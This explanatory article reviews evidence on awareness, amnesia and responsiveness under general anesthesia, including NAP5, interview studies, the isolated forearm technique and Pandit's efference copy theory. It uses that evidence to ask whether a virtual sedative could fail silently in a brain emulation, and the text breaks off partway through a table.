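# Amnesia, Awareness and Responsiveness under Anesthesia, and What They Mean for Sedated Brain Emulations

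## What is a sedated brain emulation, and why might sedation fail without anyone noticing?

A brain emulation is a computer model that aims to match a particular brain's components and internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. A sedated brain emulation would be such a model running under a virtual sedative, a change to its parameters or activity meant to make it unconscious or free of distress while researchers experiment on it. Nobody knows whether an emulation could be conscious, and some scientists and philosophers think the idea is absurd. Those who propose sedation think it is possible enough to justify a precaution. Human anesthesia is the closest thing to a test of that precaution, and its record gives some cause for worry. A patient who lies still through an operation, wakes up calm and remembers nothing may nonetheless have been awake for part of it.

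### Emulations, and the flies of 2026

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target from the same inputs and starting conditions, by whatever means. An emulation must also produce those outputs through the same internal causal steps. The report gives the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if someone asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. A true emulation would retrieve the stored memory or report that there was none.

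The distinction between simulation and emulation matters for suffering. A simulated mouse might squeal for reasons unrelated to why mice squeal, whereas an emulated mouse would squeal because its internal activity corresponded to the activity in a real mouse that squeals. Whether that activity comes with a feeling is disputed.

Building a brain emulation requires recordings of a living brain's activity, a map of its wiring (a connectome, which lists the neurons and the synapses that join them), and a computer model fitted to both. Progress has been quick only in small animals. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as of September 2025 nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The closest attempts covered about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish and about half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. Complete wiring maps existed only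 for small animals, and the largest dense reconstruction from a mouse was one cubic millimeter of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues also scored existing brain models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, and no model did well on all of them. Their survey does not cover ethics or consciousness.

Brain emulation became briefly famous in March 2026, when a company called Eon Systems announced a virtual fly with "91% behavior accuracy" (Andregg 2026, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*). The fly was built from the graph of connections between neurons, a weight for each connection based on its number of synapses, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and a simple rule for how a neuron fires. Under that rule, known as leaky integrate-and-fire, a neuron adds up its inputs while the running total slowly drains away, and it fires when the total crosses a threshold.

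Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), posted two days later, makes much more modest claims. Events in a virtual world activate identified sensory neurons, and the brain model updates. A handful of neurons that carry commands down to the body then steer a physically simulated fly with 87 joints. The movement changes what the fly senses next, and the loop repeats every 15 milliseconds. The fly follows taste cues toward food, stops to groom off virtual dust, and eats. But the walking comes from controllers trained separately to imitate real flies, vision has little influence on behavior so far, and learning and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The team also chose by hand how strongly a given neuron affects things like turning speed.

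Philip Shiu and colleagues published the underlying brain model in 2024. Shiu also worked on Eon's fly and co-wrote the 2025 survey. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes the model as a genuine whole-brain model, with 127,400 neurons, but with "highly simplified neuronal dynamics". However good its wiring, a network with fixed connections and no neuromodulation (the chemical signaling that changes how whole circuits respond) is at the simulation end of both scales that Zanichelli and colleagues use to place models between pure simulation and full emulation.

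The second wave came in September. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced the publication of a complete map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, made by the Janelia Research Campus with Google and other partners. The map has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. It includes the ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord, so a modeler can follow a signal from the senses to the neurons that drive movement. Hobbyists began using it within days. According to the Chinese news report *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (Huxiu, 2026), the first fly to go viral came from Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, who on September 5 showed a model of the new map driving a fly in the game *Minecraft*. Others had flies playing *Doom*, parking cars and slicing kebab meat. By the end of the month, Webb (2026), in *A new prayer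 for the fruit fly connectome*, reported hundreds of such demonstrations, including a fly that lives on the user's desktop.

Some onlookers began to ask whether anyone was tormenting the flies. Patrick Mineault (2026), who writes about neuroscience and AI, answered in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies, virtual fly brains are not conscious". A wiring map, he explains, records how many synapses link each pair of neurons. It omits how much current a synapse passes, its delay, and the electrical properties of each cell, so modelers have to guess, borrow or fit these values. Shiu's model gave every neuron identical parameters and scaled every connection by a single constant found by trial and error. Mineault also looked for the code behind the demonstrations and found that most of them do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that plays *Beat Saber*,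 a rhythm game, had been overtrained on one track and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, the behavior comes mainly from a flexible controller trained on top of the connectome.

These points are nearly decisive against the word "uploaded". They bear less directly on consciousness, because the missing detail rules out experience only if experience depends on it, and nobody yet knows which biological details matter even for reproducing behavior. Still, his conclusion is hard to dispute for a model this crude, and people who dislike the craze tend to accept it. Webb admits to "moral queasiness" about the demonstrations but thinks the fly connectome is unlikely to be sentient. Webb worries about the habit people are forming before someone does the same with a cat or a human baby.

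### Sandberg's precaution

Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist and philosopher then at Oxford, had taken up that later case twelve years earlier. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed a "principle of analogy" for judging how people may treat virtual animals. Under this principle, researchers should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it correspondingly (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). If it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, it is cruel to pinch the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. The argument does not depend on software being conscious. Sandberg told Live Science for *Uploading the Mind* that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer, that there is no easy way to prove it, and that the sensible policy is therefore "better safe than sorry".

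Evidence can override the assumption. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg says that if the electrical activity inside the model looks nothing like the activity in the real animal, the model is probably not close enough to worry about. Activity resembling an epileptic seizure would also suggest that there was no consciousness, though Sandberg finds that case closer to something worrying. By this standard, the 2026 fly emulations give little cause for moral concern, but an accurate mouse emulation would give more.

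Sandberg suggested that a laboratory with an accurate mouse emulation could give it virtual painkillers or build it without pain systems. The idea had already come up in a talk reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* The appeal is that a programmer could be more precise than a drug. A real painkiller spreads through the body and acts wherever it has receptors, while a programmer could, as Sandberg told Ars Technica, "literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain".

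Apart from whether it works, the plan assumes that pain is the only way an animal can suffer, as the Ars Technica article points out. Preventing fear and breathlessness would take something broader than a painkiller, which is one reason to consider sedatives. Pain is also useful. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines a company, OpenMind, that develops a human brain emulation called Emma. It argues that disabling Emma's pain center would probably impair her ability to function. OpenMind might instead monitor her for states that correspond to pain in humans and stop her from entering them. But the company has an incentive to prevent the appearance that Emma is suffering, which it could do without preventing the suffering itself.

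No one appears to have sedated an emulation, or given it a virtual painkiller, out of concern for its welfare. News coverage and preprints up to late 2026 contain arguments and thought experiments, but no known instance. Eon Systems' technical account of its fly contains nothing about pain or welfare, which is unsurprising for so simple a model. Without a track record, anyone who wants to know how a virtual sedative might fail has to look at real ones. Sandberg's principle also supports this comparison, because if an emulated mouse may have a mouse's mental life, then a copy of a drug's effects may have the drug's failings.

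### What anesthesia is made of

General anesthesia combines at least four effects: unconsciousness, amnesia, immobility and pain relief. Anesthesiologists usually produce them with several drugs, and one drug can fail while the others work.

Propofol, which is injected into a vein, or an inhaled vapor such as sevoflurane makes the patient unconscious. Midazolam, a relative of Valium, strongly blocks the formation of new memories. At modest doses, a patient may chat with the surgical team and follow instructions but later not remember it. Fentanyl and other opioids dull pain but do not reliably put anyone to sleep. Rocuronium, a neuromuscular blocker, stops nerves from signaling muscles, so the patient lies still for the surgeon and needs a machine to breathe for them. It removes neither consciousness nor sensation, so a patient given only rocuronium would be limp but fully awake and would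 feel the surgery.

The effects overlap, since propofol also impairs memory at low doses and the inhaled vapors also suppress movement. But each drug produces them to different degrees and at different doses, so a patient can be paralyzed and unable to form memories while still conscious.

Three terms from earlier work on anesthesia help to describe such cases. *Mechanisms Underlying Disorders of Consciousness* (Luppi, Cain and colleagues, 2021) uses them to classify patients with severe brain injuries.

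- *Consciousness* is having any subjective experience at all, whatever it is about. Someone dreaming of a missed train is conscious.
- *Connectedness* is experience of the surrounding world. The dreamer becomes connected on hearing the alarm clock as an alarm clock. Until then the experience is disconnected, as it also can be under the anesthetic ketamine.
- *Responsiveness* is purposeful behavior in answer to a stimulus or command, such as reaching over to switch the alarm off. A reflex, like a knee jerking under a doctor's hammer, does not count.

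Sleep paralysis is an everyday example of connected consciousness without responsiveness. The sleeper wakes and can see the room, but cannot move for some seconds or minutes because the paralysis that normally accompanies dreaming sleep has not yet lifted. Surgical patients who are aware under a neuromuscular blocker are also conscious but unable to move. Some anesthetized patients can squeeze a hand on command if the paralyzing drug never reaches that arm. Luppi and colleagues estimate that roughly 15 to 20% of behaviorally unresponsive patients with brain injuries may be conscious, which doctors would miss if they judged by behavior alone.

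Memory can be divided in a similar way. Explicit memory is memory that a person can consciously report, like what they had for breakfast. Implicit memory is a lasting effect of an event on behavior or feeling without conscious recollection, as when someone hums a tune all afternoon without remembering that they heard it in a shop that morning. A drug might prevent explicit memory but spare implicit memory. Anterograde amnesia is the failure to form lasting memories after a drug takes effect. For example, a drunk person can be awake and talking at a party and later not remember the conversation.

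Suppose a laboratory gives an emulated mouse a virtual sedative and performs a procedure that would hurt a real mouse. The emulated mouse lies still throughout. Afterward it explores its virtual cage, eats, and shows no fear of the place where the procedure happened. Successful sedation would produce this behavior, but so would paralysis combined with amnesia. The sedative might have cut the route from the emulated brain to the emulated muscles and blocked the storage of memories, while leaving whatever the mouse was experiencing untouched.

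The first half of that failure could easily happen by accident. In the brain model that Eon Systems uses, a rapidly looming shape excites the neurons that trigger a fly's escape. The team has not yet implemented escape in the body, so the fly would stay where it is. Nothing suggests that this distresses the fly. But in an emulated mouse accurate enough for Sandberg's principle to apply, a similar missing connection would make the mouse look calm. If the mouse had also formed no memory of the procedure, neither its behavior at the time nor any later report would reveal whether it had actually been calm.

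## How often do patients wake during anesthesia, and how many remember it?

The doubt about the motionless emulated mouse applies equally to a paralyzed patient. Researchers have tried to settle it by asking patients afterward what they remember, or by keeping one hand free of the paralyzing drug and asking patients to squeeze with it during anesthesia. Patients respond with the hand 20 to 900 times more often than they report memories, depending on how researchers collect the memories.

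### Awareness that patients remember

Accidental awareness occurs when a patient becomes conscious during intended general anesthesia, though doctors usually count only patients who remember it. The largest study of it is the Fifth National Audit Project, or NAP5, which covered the United Kingdom and Ireland. From June 2012 to May 2013, hospitals passed on reports of awareness that patients volunteered to clinical staff. The auditors did not interview anyone to look for cases. The event could have happened at any time, and the Royal College of Anaesthetists' *NAP5* mentions delays of up to 62 years between the event and the report.

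A committee then judged the reports and accepted 141 of 300, according to *Accidental awareness during general anaesthesia* (Odor, 2026). To turn this into a rate, the auditors also surveyed how many anesthetics hospitals give. *5th National Audit Project (NAP5) on accidental awareness during general anaesthesia* (2014) reports about 1 case in 19,600 anesthetics, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 in 16,700 to 1 in 23,450. With 141 cases, that rate implies roughly 2.8 million anesthetics a year. The method divides one year's reports, some of them about operations decades earlier, by one year's anesthetics, so it works only if the number of old cases reported each year is fairly steady.

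The rate was about 1 in 8,200 with a neuromuscular blocker and about 1 in 135,900 without one, a roughly seventeenfold difference. The second figure rests on few cases and could plausibly lie anywhere from 1 in 78,600 to 1 in 299,000, but even 1 in 78,600 would leave a large gap. Blockers do not themselves wake patients, and Odor's explanation is that they remove the best warning sign of light anesthesia. Patients who are too lightly anesthetized normally move when the surgeon cuts, and the anesthesiologist gives them more anesthetic. Paralyzed patients cannot move, so the mistake goes on for longer. Part of the difference may also arise because people who need a blocker tend to have bigger operations.

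About two-thirds of the cases (82) arose while patients were going under or coming round, and the rest (43) during the main part of the anesthetic. Some patients who reported awareness at the end of surgery were waking on schedule but had not yet regained the use of their muscles, which felt to them like waking during the operation. The rate was especially high for cesarean sections, at about 1 in 670. According to Odor, obstetric patients received 0.8% of the general anesthetics but accounted for almost 10% of the awareness reports.

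### Why interviews find more cases

NAP5 could count only people who came forward. Other researchers interview every patient, usually with a short list of questions that an anesthetist named Brice devised. Interviewers ask for the last thing the patient remembers before going to sleep, the first thing after waking, and anything in between. They also ask about dreams and the worst part of the operation, and often repeat the questions days or weeks later.

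Interviews turn up far more cases. In 2000, Sandin and colleagues found awareness in roughly 1 in 600 of about 12,000 patients in Sweden. In 2004, Sebel and colleagues found a rate of 0.13%, or about 1 in 770, at several American hospitals. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Is hyperlipidemia a potential protective factor against intraoperative awareness in cardiac surgery?*, list these results beside others from outside heart surgery that range from 0.10% in Australia to 1.05% in Thailand. The usual summary of one to two patients per thousand is a fair average, with some outliers. Awareness is more common in heart surgery. Zheng and colleagues interviewed 1,874 heart patients in Beijing and confirmed awareness in 46 of them (2.5%). One remembered the surgeon saying that five bypass grafts were done and that two nurses had done a great job.

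Methods that fall between waiting for reports and interviewing every patient produce intermediate rates. *A 7-Year Retrospective Multisource Analysis on the Incidence of Anesthesia Awareness* searched existing sources of information on cancer patients and found two certain cases. *Inhalation of volatile anesthetics via a laryngeal mask* drew on routine bedside visits within a day of surgery. Nineteen patients claimed to have been aware, and a committee accepted sixteen of the claims. SNAP-1, a British study, used the more thorough method of structured interviews. Its result appears in *Accidental awareness during general anaesthesia* (2018), an older review with the same title as Odor's.

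| How the cases came to light | Patients | Remembered awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Patients came forward unprompted (NAP5) | about 2.8 million anesthetics | 1 in 19,600 |
| Researchers searched existing sources | 21,099 | 1 in 10,550 |
| Staff made routine bedside visits | 61,436 | 1 in 3,840 |
| Researchers held structured interviews (SNAP-1) | not given here | 1 in 800 |
| Researchers interviewed every patient (Sandin) | about 12,000 | 1 in 600 |

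These groups of patients differ in more than the questions they answered. The bedside-visit study, for example, left out the sickest patients and anyone who went to intensive care. But NAP5 and SNAP-1 took place in the same country within about two years of each other, so a change in the reliability of British anesthetics is unlikely to explain the twenty-four-fold difference between their rates. If the SNAP-1 rate applied to all the anesthetics behind the NAP5 estimate, about 3,500 patients a year would have reported awareness if interviewed, compared with the 141 reports that NAP5 accepted.

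Odor thinks much of the difference lies in how memories come back. Some return only with a cue. Waking normally at the end of the operation is also easier to make sense of, and the memory of it can crowd out the earlier one. Other patients remember but say nothing, perhaps because they do not want to seem ungrateful. But interviews can pick up false cases, because a direct question can draw out a dream or a scrap of memory from the recovery room. Zheng and colleagues confirmed 46 cases and classed another 37 patients as possible cases for this sort of reason. Odor therefore regards interviews as more sensitive and unprompted reports as more specific.

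*Detection method of intraoperative awareness* randomly assigned patients to answer either the Brice questions or a question about satisfaction with the anesthetic. The Brice questions found awareness in 0.6% of patients at first and in 0.4% a day later. The satisfaction question found no cases. The trial was small for such a rare event, so a few patients account for the whole difference. In an earlier comparison by Mashour, Brice interviews also found more awareness than routine quality-assurance questions (0.1% versus 0.02%).

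The gap between interview results and unprompted reports also varies with the kind of patient, so no single multiplier converts one into the other. Odor and colleagues directly questioned 3,000 British women after obstetric surgery under general anesthesia and found awareness in as many as 1 in 256. That is less than three times NAP5's rate for cesareans, 1 in 670, which came from unprompted reports.

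Low counts of awareness in recent trials are easy to misjudge. *Reassessing pharmacologic amnesia* discusses the 2025 B-Free trial, in which hospitals alternated between two policies on benzodiazepines, the drug family that includes midazolam. None of its 19,768 patients spontaneously reported awareness. At NAP5's rate, only one report would be expected, and there would be none about a third of the time by chance. At the interview rate, 20 to 40 of those patients would have remembered something if asked. A small count can also look alarming as a percentage. A 2026 trial with 56 patients found awareness in 10.7% of its control group, which was probably three people.

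*Trajectories of Recovery after Intravenous propofol versus inhaled VolatilE anaesthesia (THRIVE)* (2025) describes an American trial comparing propofol infusions with inhaled anesthetics. According to UCSF, it will enroll 13,000 patients and test whether propofol raises the risk of awareness by no more than 0.2 percentage points. That margin is as large as the rate most interview studies find, so even this trial could miss a doubling of the risk.

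### Asking during the operation

Unlike all of these methods, the isolated forearm technique does not depend on memory. Michael Tunstall, a British anesthetist, described it in 1977 as a way to detect wakefulness during cesarean sections. Anesthetists kept doses low in these operations because the drugs could also affect the baby, so he had reason to suspect some mothers were awake.

The technique works because a neuromuscular blocker travels in the blood. If no blood reaches the forearm while the drug is circulating, the hand keeps its strength. The University of Auckland's *ConsCIOUS2*, a protocol for one of the studies described below, gives the steps in detail.

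1. Before the operation, the researchers check that the patient can follow the commands while awake.
2. The anesthesiologist gives the drugs that should make the patient unconscious.
3. A researcher inflates a blood pressure cuff on one arm to 50 mmHg above the patient's systolic pressure, the peak pressure of each heartbeat. Blood stops flowing into the part of the arm beyond the cuff.
4. The anesthesiologist injects the blocker through a vein in the other arm. It paralyzes the rest of the body.
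5. Just before intubation, when the anesthesiologist passes a breathing tube into the windpipe, the researcher says the patient's name and asks for a squeeze of the hand.
6. Within ten seconds of the tube passing the vocal cords, the researcher starts a second set of commands, which takes less than two minutes. One of them asks the patient to squeeze twice if in pain.
7. A nerve monitor confirms that the hand was able to move.
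8. After 20 minutes, the researcher lets the cuff down.

The patient can still move the hand after the cuff is deflated because little of the muscle blocker is circulating by then, according to *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*. If the anesthesiologist needs to give more blocker, the researcher reinflates the cuff first. The Auckland protocol calls for further commands at the first incision and every 30 minutes after that, when the researchers can reach the hand.

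Without the nerve monitor, a still hand could mean either that the patient is unconscious or that the cuff leaked. Even with the monitor, Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018) point out in *Isolated forearm technique*, a patient may hear the command but be too weak to squeeze, and isolating the less practiced hand makes a missed response more likely. A hand can also close without the patient having understood anything. What a squeeze shows about experience is disputed, but researchers count a squeeze on command as a sign of connected consciousness.

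In Tunstall's 1979 study of 32 women having cesareans, in two groups of 16, 23 responded at some point, nearly all of them in the first minutes. The paper's title refers to "amnesic wakefulness", so he was already thinking of patients who wake and then forget.

### Two large studies of ordinary operations

For decades, researchers used the technique mostly in small studies with unusual doses. To see what happens in routine practice, Robert Sanders and colleagues recruited 260 adults at six sites and let each patient's own doctors choose the anesthetic. In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), they reported that twelve patients, or 4.6%, responded after intubation. Given the sample size, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. Five of the twelve squeezed again to signal pain. The team later questioned 253 of the 260 patients, and none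 remembered anything from the operation.

The researchers had expected more responses, because earlier work suggested a rate as high as 37% after a painful stimulus, but they still called their own figure conservative. Responders were younger than non-responders, averaging 39 years old versus 51. Half of the responders showed signs of sympathetic activation, the body's stress reaction, compared with 2.4% of non-responders.

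Among patients under 40 the rate was 11%, which led to a second study of that age group. Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues (2022), in *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults*, followed 338 patients aged 18 to 40, and 37 (11%) responded. Women responded more than twice as often as men (31 of 232 against 6 of 106). According to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022), nearly half of the responders indicated that they were in pain.

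An anesthetized patient's hand might close at the sound of any voice, so Lennertz and colleagues added a control in which they spoke nonsense statements to the patients. Thirteen patients responded to the command but not to the nonsense, and four did the reverse. If a squeeze were equally likely after either, a split at least this uneven among those seventeen patients would occur about 5% of the time. This is modest evidence that patients were responding to the words and not just to a voice. The four who squeezed only after nonsense suggest that a few of the thirteen also squeezed by chance, so the rate of understanding may be a little below the rate of responding.

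Both studies found that patients were less likely to respond when they kept receiving anesthetic until the breathing tube went in. Anesthesiologists often give a single dose of a drug such as propofol, then wait for the blocker to work before they insert the tube. The dose begins to wear off during the wait, and the tube is a strong stimulus. In the 2017 study, patients who breathed an anesthetic vapor during this interval had about a fifth of the odds of responding, after adjustment for age. In the younger group, continuous anesthesia before the tube cut the odds by more than half (odds ratio 0.43, confidence interval 0.20 to 0.96). This agrees with NAP5, where most remembered awareness came at the beginning or end of anesthesia. Much of the responding measured in these studies is therefore preventable.

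### Why the pooled rate is so much higher

A widely quoted figure, 34.8%, is several times larger than either of these. It comes from Linassi and colleagues, who combined 22 forearm studies and found that 393 of 1,131 patients responded at some point. During the first phase of anesthesia, 19.7% of patients responded. Among those also tested later, 31.2% responded during the main part of the anesthetic. An August 2026 review, *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, still quotes the 34.8%.

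The 2017 study is one of the 22 and includes nearly a quarter of the patients. In the other 21 studies, which averaged about 40 patients and mostly did not sample routine practice, 381 of 871 patients responded (44%). That is almost ten times the 4.6% found in the 2017 study, the one large study of routine practice.

Their doses were often low. Two of the anesthesiologists on the team, who did not know the forearm results, rated 16 of the 34 drug regimens as light. *Making brain monitoring routine*, a review from June 2026, also notes that forearm studies often used intentionally low doses. Several studies were testing how well a brain monitor tracked wakefulness, so they needed some patients to wake. The pooled data do not show how much the low doses mattered. Linassi and colleagues found a trend toward more responses with light regimens, but it was not statistically significant. They did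 find significantly fewer responses during the main part of the anesthetic in older patients and in patients who had received a sedative or similar drug beforehand.

Across the studies in the meta-analysis, women having cesareans were about a third of the patients (385) but gave more than half of the responses (202). They were at higher risk because they were young and female, and because older regimens deliberately kept anesthesia light to protect the baby.

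Researchers also gave some patients many more chances to respond. Sanders and colleagues looked at a short period after intubation. Gaitini, Vaida and colleagues, in *Awareness detection during Caesarean section under general anaesthesia using EEG spectrum analysis*, tested 50 women every minute from the start of anesthesia until the baby was born, and 18 responded. Testing every minute can detect a brief awakening that a short check after intubation would miss.

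For a healthy adult having an ordinary operation today, 5% to 11% shortly after intubation is a better estimate than the pooled 34.8%. The pooled figure reflects light or unusual anesthetics and repeated testing. No average describes the underlying studies well, because their results range from 0 of 68 patients to 12 of 12. The results of the two modern studies concern the first minutes after intubation, so they provide little evidence about the rest of the operation.

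### How many responders remember?

The contrast between 12 responders and no memories is easy to overstate. Suppose that every responder has the same chance *p* of remembering something, and that all 12 were among the 253 patients whom the team questioned. The chance that none of them remembers is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 12 times. The upper limit comes from finding the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

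(1 − *p*)¹² = 0.05, so 1 − *p* = 0.779 and *p* = 0.221.

If 22% of such patients remembered, about one in twenty groups of 12 would still include nobody who did. The result therefore doesn't show that responders never remember, but it does rule out, with 95% confidence, that more than about 22% do. We can say that most responders forget, and that relying on their later reports would have missed all 12. If some of the seven patients who were not questioned were responders, the limit would be higher.

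The same reasoning applies to the other 248 patients, and it is even less surprising that none of them reported remembering being awake. Interview studies find one or two cases per thousand patients, so the expected number among 253 patients is about a third of a case. The 2017 result would be compatible with any overall rate of remembered awareness up to about 1.2%.

The study of young adults gives a tighter upper limit of about 8% on the share of responders who remember, because none of its 37 responders remembered the commands. One participant clearly recalled the surgery, but it is unclear from the University of Sydney's announcement whether this person had squeezed the researcher's hand. If they had, the limit rises to about 12%. Dividing the interview rate by the forearm rate gives another estimate. If about 0.15% of patients remember being aware and about 4.6% respond, then around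 3% of responders remember, assuming that everyone who remembers would also have responded. The two rates come from different patients and cover different parts of the operation, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

In some forearm studies, responders remembered much more often. According to figures compiled by Linassi and colleagues, 37 of 56 patients in a 2003 study by Kerssens and colleagues responded, and 9 patients later had explicit recall, about a quarter of the number who responded. The anesthetic in that study was light, because the anesthesiologists aimed for brain-monitor readings just above the range that guidelines recommend. In a 2006 study by Russell, all 12 patients responded during the main part of the anesthetic and 4 remembered. In a 1993 cesarean study by King and colleagues, 29 of 30 women responded, all in the first ten minutes, and none remembered anything.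 Brief wakefulness may be easier to forget, though a few small studies that used different drugs are not enough to prove it.

Across all the studies that checked for recall, Linassi and colleagues counted 30 patients with memories out of 485 questioned, or 6.2%. The 485 include patients who never responded. Five of the 30 may have been misclassified, because they come from a 1997 study by Russell and Wang in which nobody responded and whose title reports an "absence of memory". Without that study, there are 25 patients with memories and 203 responders. Even if all 25 had responded, only about 12% of responders remembered.

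All of these figures come from tested patients, and testing can change the outcome. Under the Auckland protocol, the researcher tells the anesthesiologist when a patient responds, and the anesthesiologist may then deepen the anesthetic. This is good care, but it may cut short the episode the researchers want to study. Untested patients get no such correction, so they may stay awake longer and remember more often than the responders in these studies.

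## Are patients who respond conscious, and are they in pain?

A patient who squeezes a researcher's hand during an operation seems to have heard a request, understood it and acted on it. Most researchers who use the isolated forearm technique therefore treat the patient as conscious. Jaideep Pandit, an anesthesiologist at Oxford, suspects that many responders are in an in-between state, able to follow a simple instruction without the frightened awareness people imagine when they think of waking in surgery. Patients can seldom settle this disagreement about what they experienced, because most of them don't remember it afterward.

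### Two readings of a squeeze

Sanders and colleagues adopted the more common interpretation, that patients who respond are conscious. Their paper, *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*, describes the isolated forearm technique as a way to assess consciousness of the external world. Linassi and colleagues call it the current gold standard for detecting connected consciousness.

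*General Anesthesia* (Bonhomme, Staquet and colleagues, 2019) includes a table of anesthetic states in which only patients in connected consciousness respond purposefully to a command. If the table is right, a patient who squeezes on command is conscious, provided the squeeze is purposeful.

Patients who respond may not be conscious. Nilsen, Juel and colleagues (2022), in *Are we really unconscious in "unconscious" states?*, mention the argument that even complex behavior is an unreliable sign of experience. Sleepwalkers can find their way around a house. People with blindsight, which is caused by damage to the visual part of the brain, say they see nothing in part of their visual field but can often guess correctly what is there. Perhaps a patient's hand can also obey a voice without conscious experience. Both comparisons are uncertain, though. Some researchers think people with blindsight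 have faint visual experiences and are reluctant to report them. Nilsen and colleagues think the forearm results suggest that patients under general anesthesia often remain conscious enough for some voluntary actions.

Pandit set out his alternative in a jointly published 2015 debate with Ian Russell, who ran many of the forearm studies, and Michael Wang. He reviewed 31 trials and proposed a numerical scale of responses, from no response at all up to a movement that the patient starts in order to alert the researcher. He argued that each type of response reflects a different degree of unconsciousness. He describes some patients in the middle of the scale as being in a state he calls dysanesthesia, in which their consciousness is impaired enough for surgery to go ahead, but they keep some wakefulness and may be able to remember it later. Pandit therefore claims that responders' experience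 is unlike that of an ordinary person awake on an operating table, not that they experience nothing.

Russell and Wang replied that the types of response are less distinct than the scale implies, and that the technique itself rules out the higher ones. They also thought fine distinctions were dangerous, because an anesthesiologist who regards a squeezing patient as merely dysanesthetic might leave the anesthetic too light, and the patient might then become fully aware. They recommended treating every response as a sign of wakefulness. This is good advice for an operating room, where extra anesthetic usually does less harm than leaving a patient awake, but it doesn't show that every responder is awake.

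### Patients who do not raise the alarm

Pandit's main evidence is that responders in the forearm studies almost never wave their one working hand, clench it or grab someone, as a person who woke up during surgery presumably would. They lie still until someone gives a command, move their fingers, and then lie still again. About 11% of the cases in Pandit's review involved jerky movements, but these did not always coincide with anything painful.

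Pandit's other evidence comes from patients who receive no neuromuscular blocker, and so could move any part of their bodies if they woke. In one of his studies, 100 consecutive patients had urological surgery without a blocker and heard commands every two minutes, from the start of anesthesia until they were fully awake. Twenty-four moved during surgery, but none moved in response to a command. Even at the end, when patients were moving to push out the breathing device, they did not obey commands until they had woken. A second study brought the total to 300 patients, with no responses to command, although the anesthetic was about as light as in many forearm studies.

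If unparalyzed patients responded at the 4.6% rate that Sanders and colleagues found, about 14 of the 300 would have done so. None did, so the difference is real, and the true rate among unparalyzed patients is unlikely to be much above 1%. Pandit calls the pattern paradoxical because, at similar depths of anesthesia, unparalyzed patients move by themselves but ignore commands, while patients paralyzed except for one forearm obey commands but seldom move by themselves.

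More ordinary explanations could account for part of this. Sanders and colleagues gave their commands just after intubation, whereas the urology patients had a breathing device that sits above the vocal cords and provokes less of a reaction than a tube passing between them. The 24 who moved also received more anesthetic, so the patients closest to waking were the most likely to go back under before they could answer anyone. If so, their silence would show only that unparalyzed patients seldom wake, and it would be weak evidence about the experience of paralyzed patients who do respond.

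### The efference copy theory

Pandit proposed a deeper explanation in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, published in September 2025, drawing on the work of Ray Guillery, the anatomist who taught him at Oxford. Textbooks usually present perception and movement as separate systems, in which signals pass from the senses to the brain, the brain decides, and the muscles act. This model does not easily explain how animals tell their own movements apart from events in the world. An earthworm pulls back when something touches it but not when it feels the identical touch of the ground as it crawls, and people cannot tickle themselves for much the same reason.

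Guillery's explanation relied on the branching of sensory nerve pathways. It works like this:

1. A stimulus, such as a cut, sends a signal up the spinal cord. The pathway branches on its way to the cortex, the outer layer of the brain.
2. One branch reaches motor neurons directly, and they begin a movement before the cortex is involved.
3. The other branch carries the sensory signal to the cortex, along with a copy of the command that has already gone to the muscles. This is the efference copy.
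4. The movement produces sensations of its own, such as touch and a change in the position of a limb, and these also travel to the cortex.
5. The cortex compares these sensations with what the command should have produced. If they match, it has nothing more to do, and the person may never notice having moved.
6. If they do not match, either the surroundings have changed or the movement has failed. The cortex has to resolve the uncertainty and send new commands, and this work arouses it.

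Guillery compared the cortex to a general who hears that the enemy is at the river and that a squadron has already gone to the bridge. The general can relax if the squadron drives the enemy off, but has to take charge if it never arrives. Guillery also made the much bolder claim that consciousness arises from movement, and especially from this kind of mismatch between the action the cortex has been told about and what actually happens.

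A neuromuscular blocker guarantees a mismatch between the brain's commands to the muscles and the feedback it receives. The lower parts of the brain keep sending commands, the muscles don't move, and the commands grow stronger. On Pandit's theory, paralysis therefore pushes a lightly anesthetized brain toward waking. Anesthesiologists once thought that paralysis helped keep the brain asleep by reducing the signals it received from the body. The Liverpool technique, an older British method that is now discredited, relied on heavy paralysis and relatively little of the drugs that cause unconsciousness. Pandit contrasts paralysis with spinal and epidural anesthesia, which block signals in both directions, so the brain gets no feedback to compare with its commands. Patients under these blocks are comfortable and often a little drowsy.

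Pandit applies the theory to four situations:

| Situation | What patients do | Pandit's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Deep anesthesia | They do not move, either to surgery or to commands | The anesthetic silences the network along with much else |
| Inadequate anesthesia and complete paralysis | They try to move and cannot, and some remember a traumatic experience | Every command to move fails, and the mismatch wakes the cortex |
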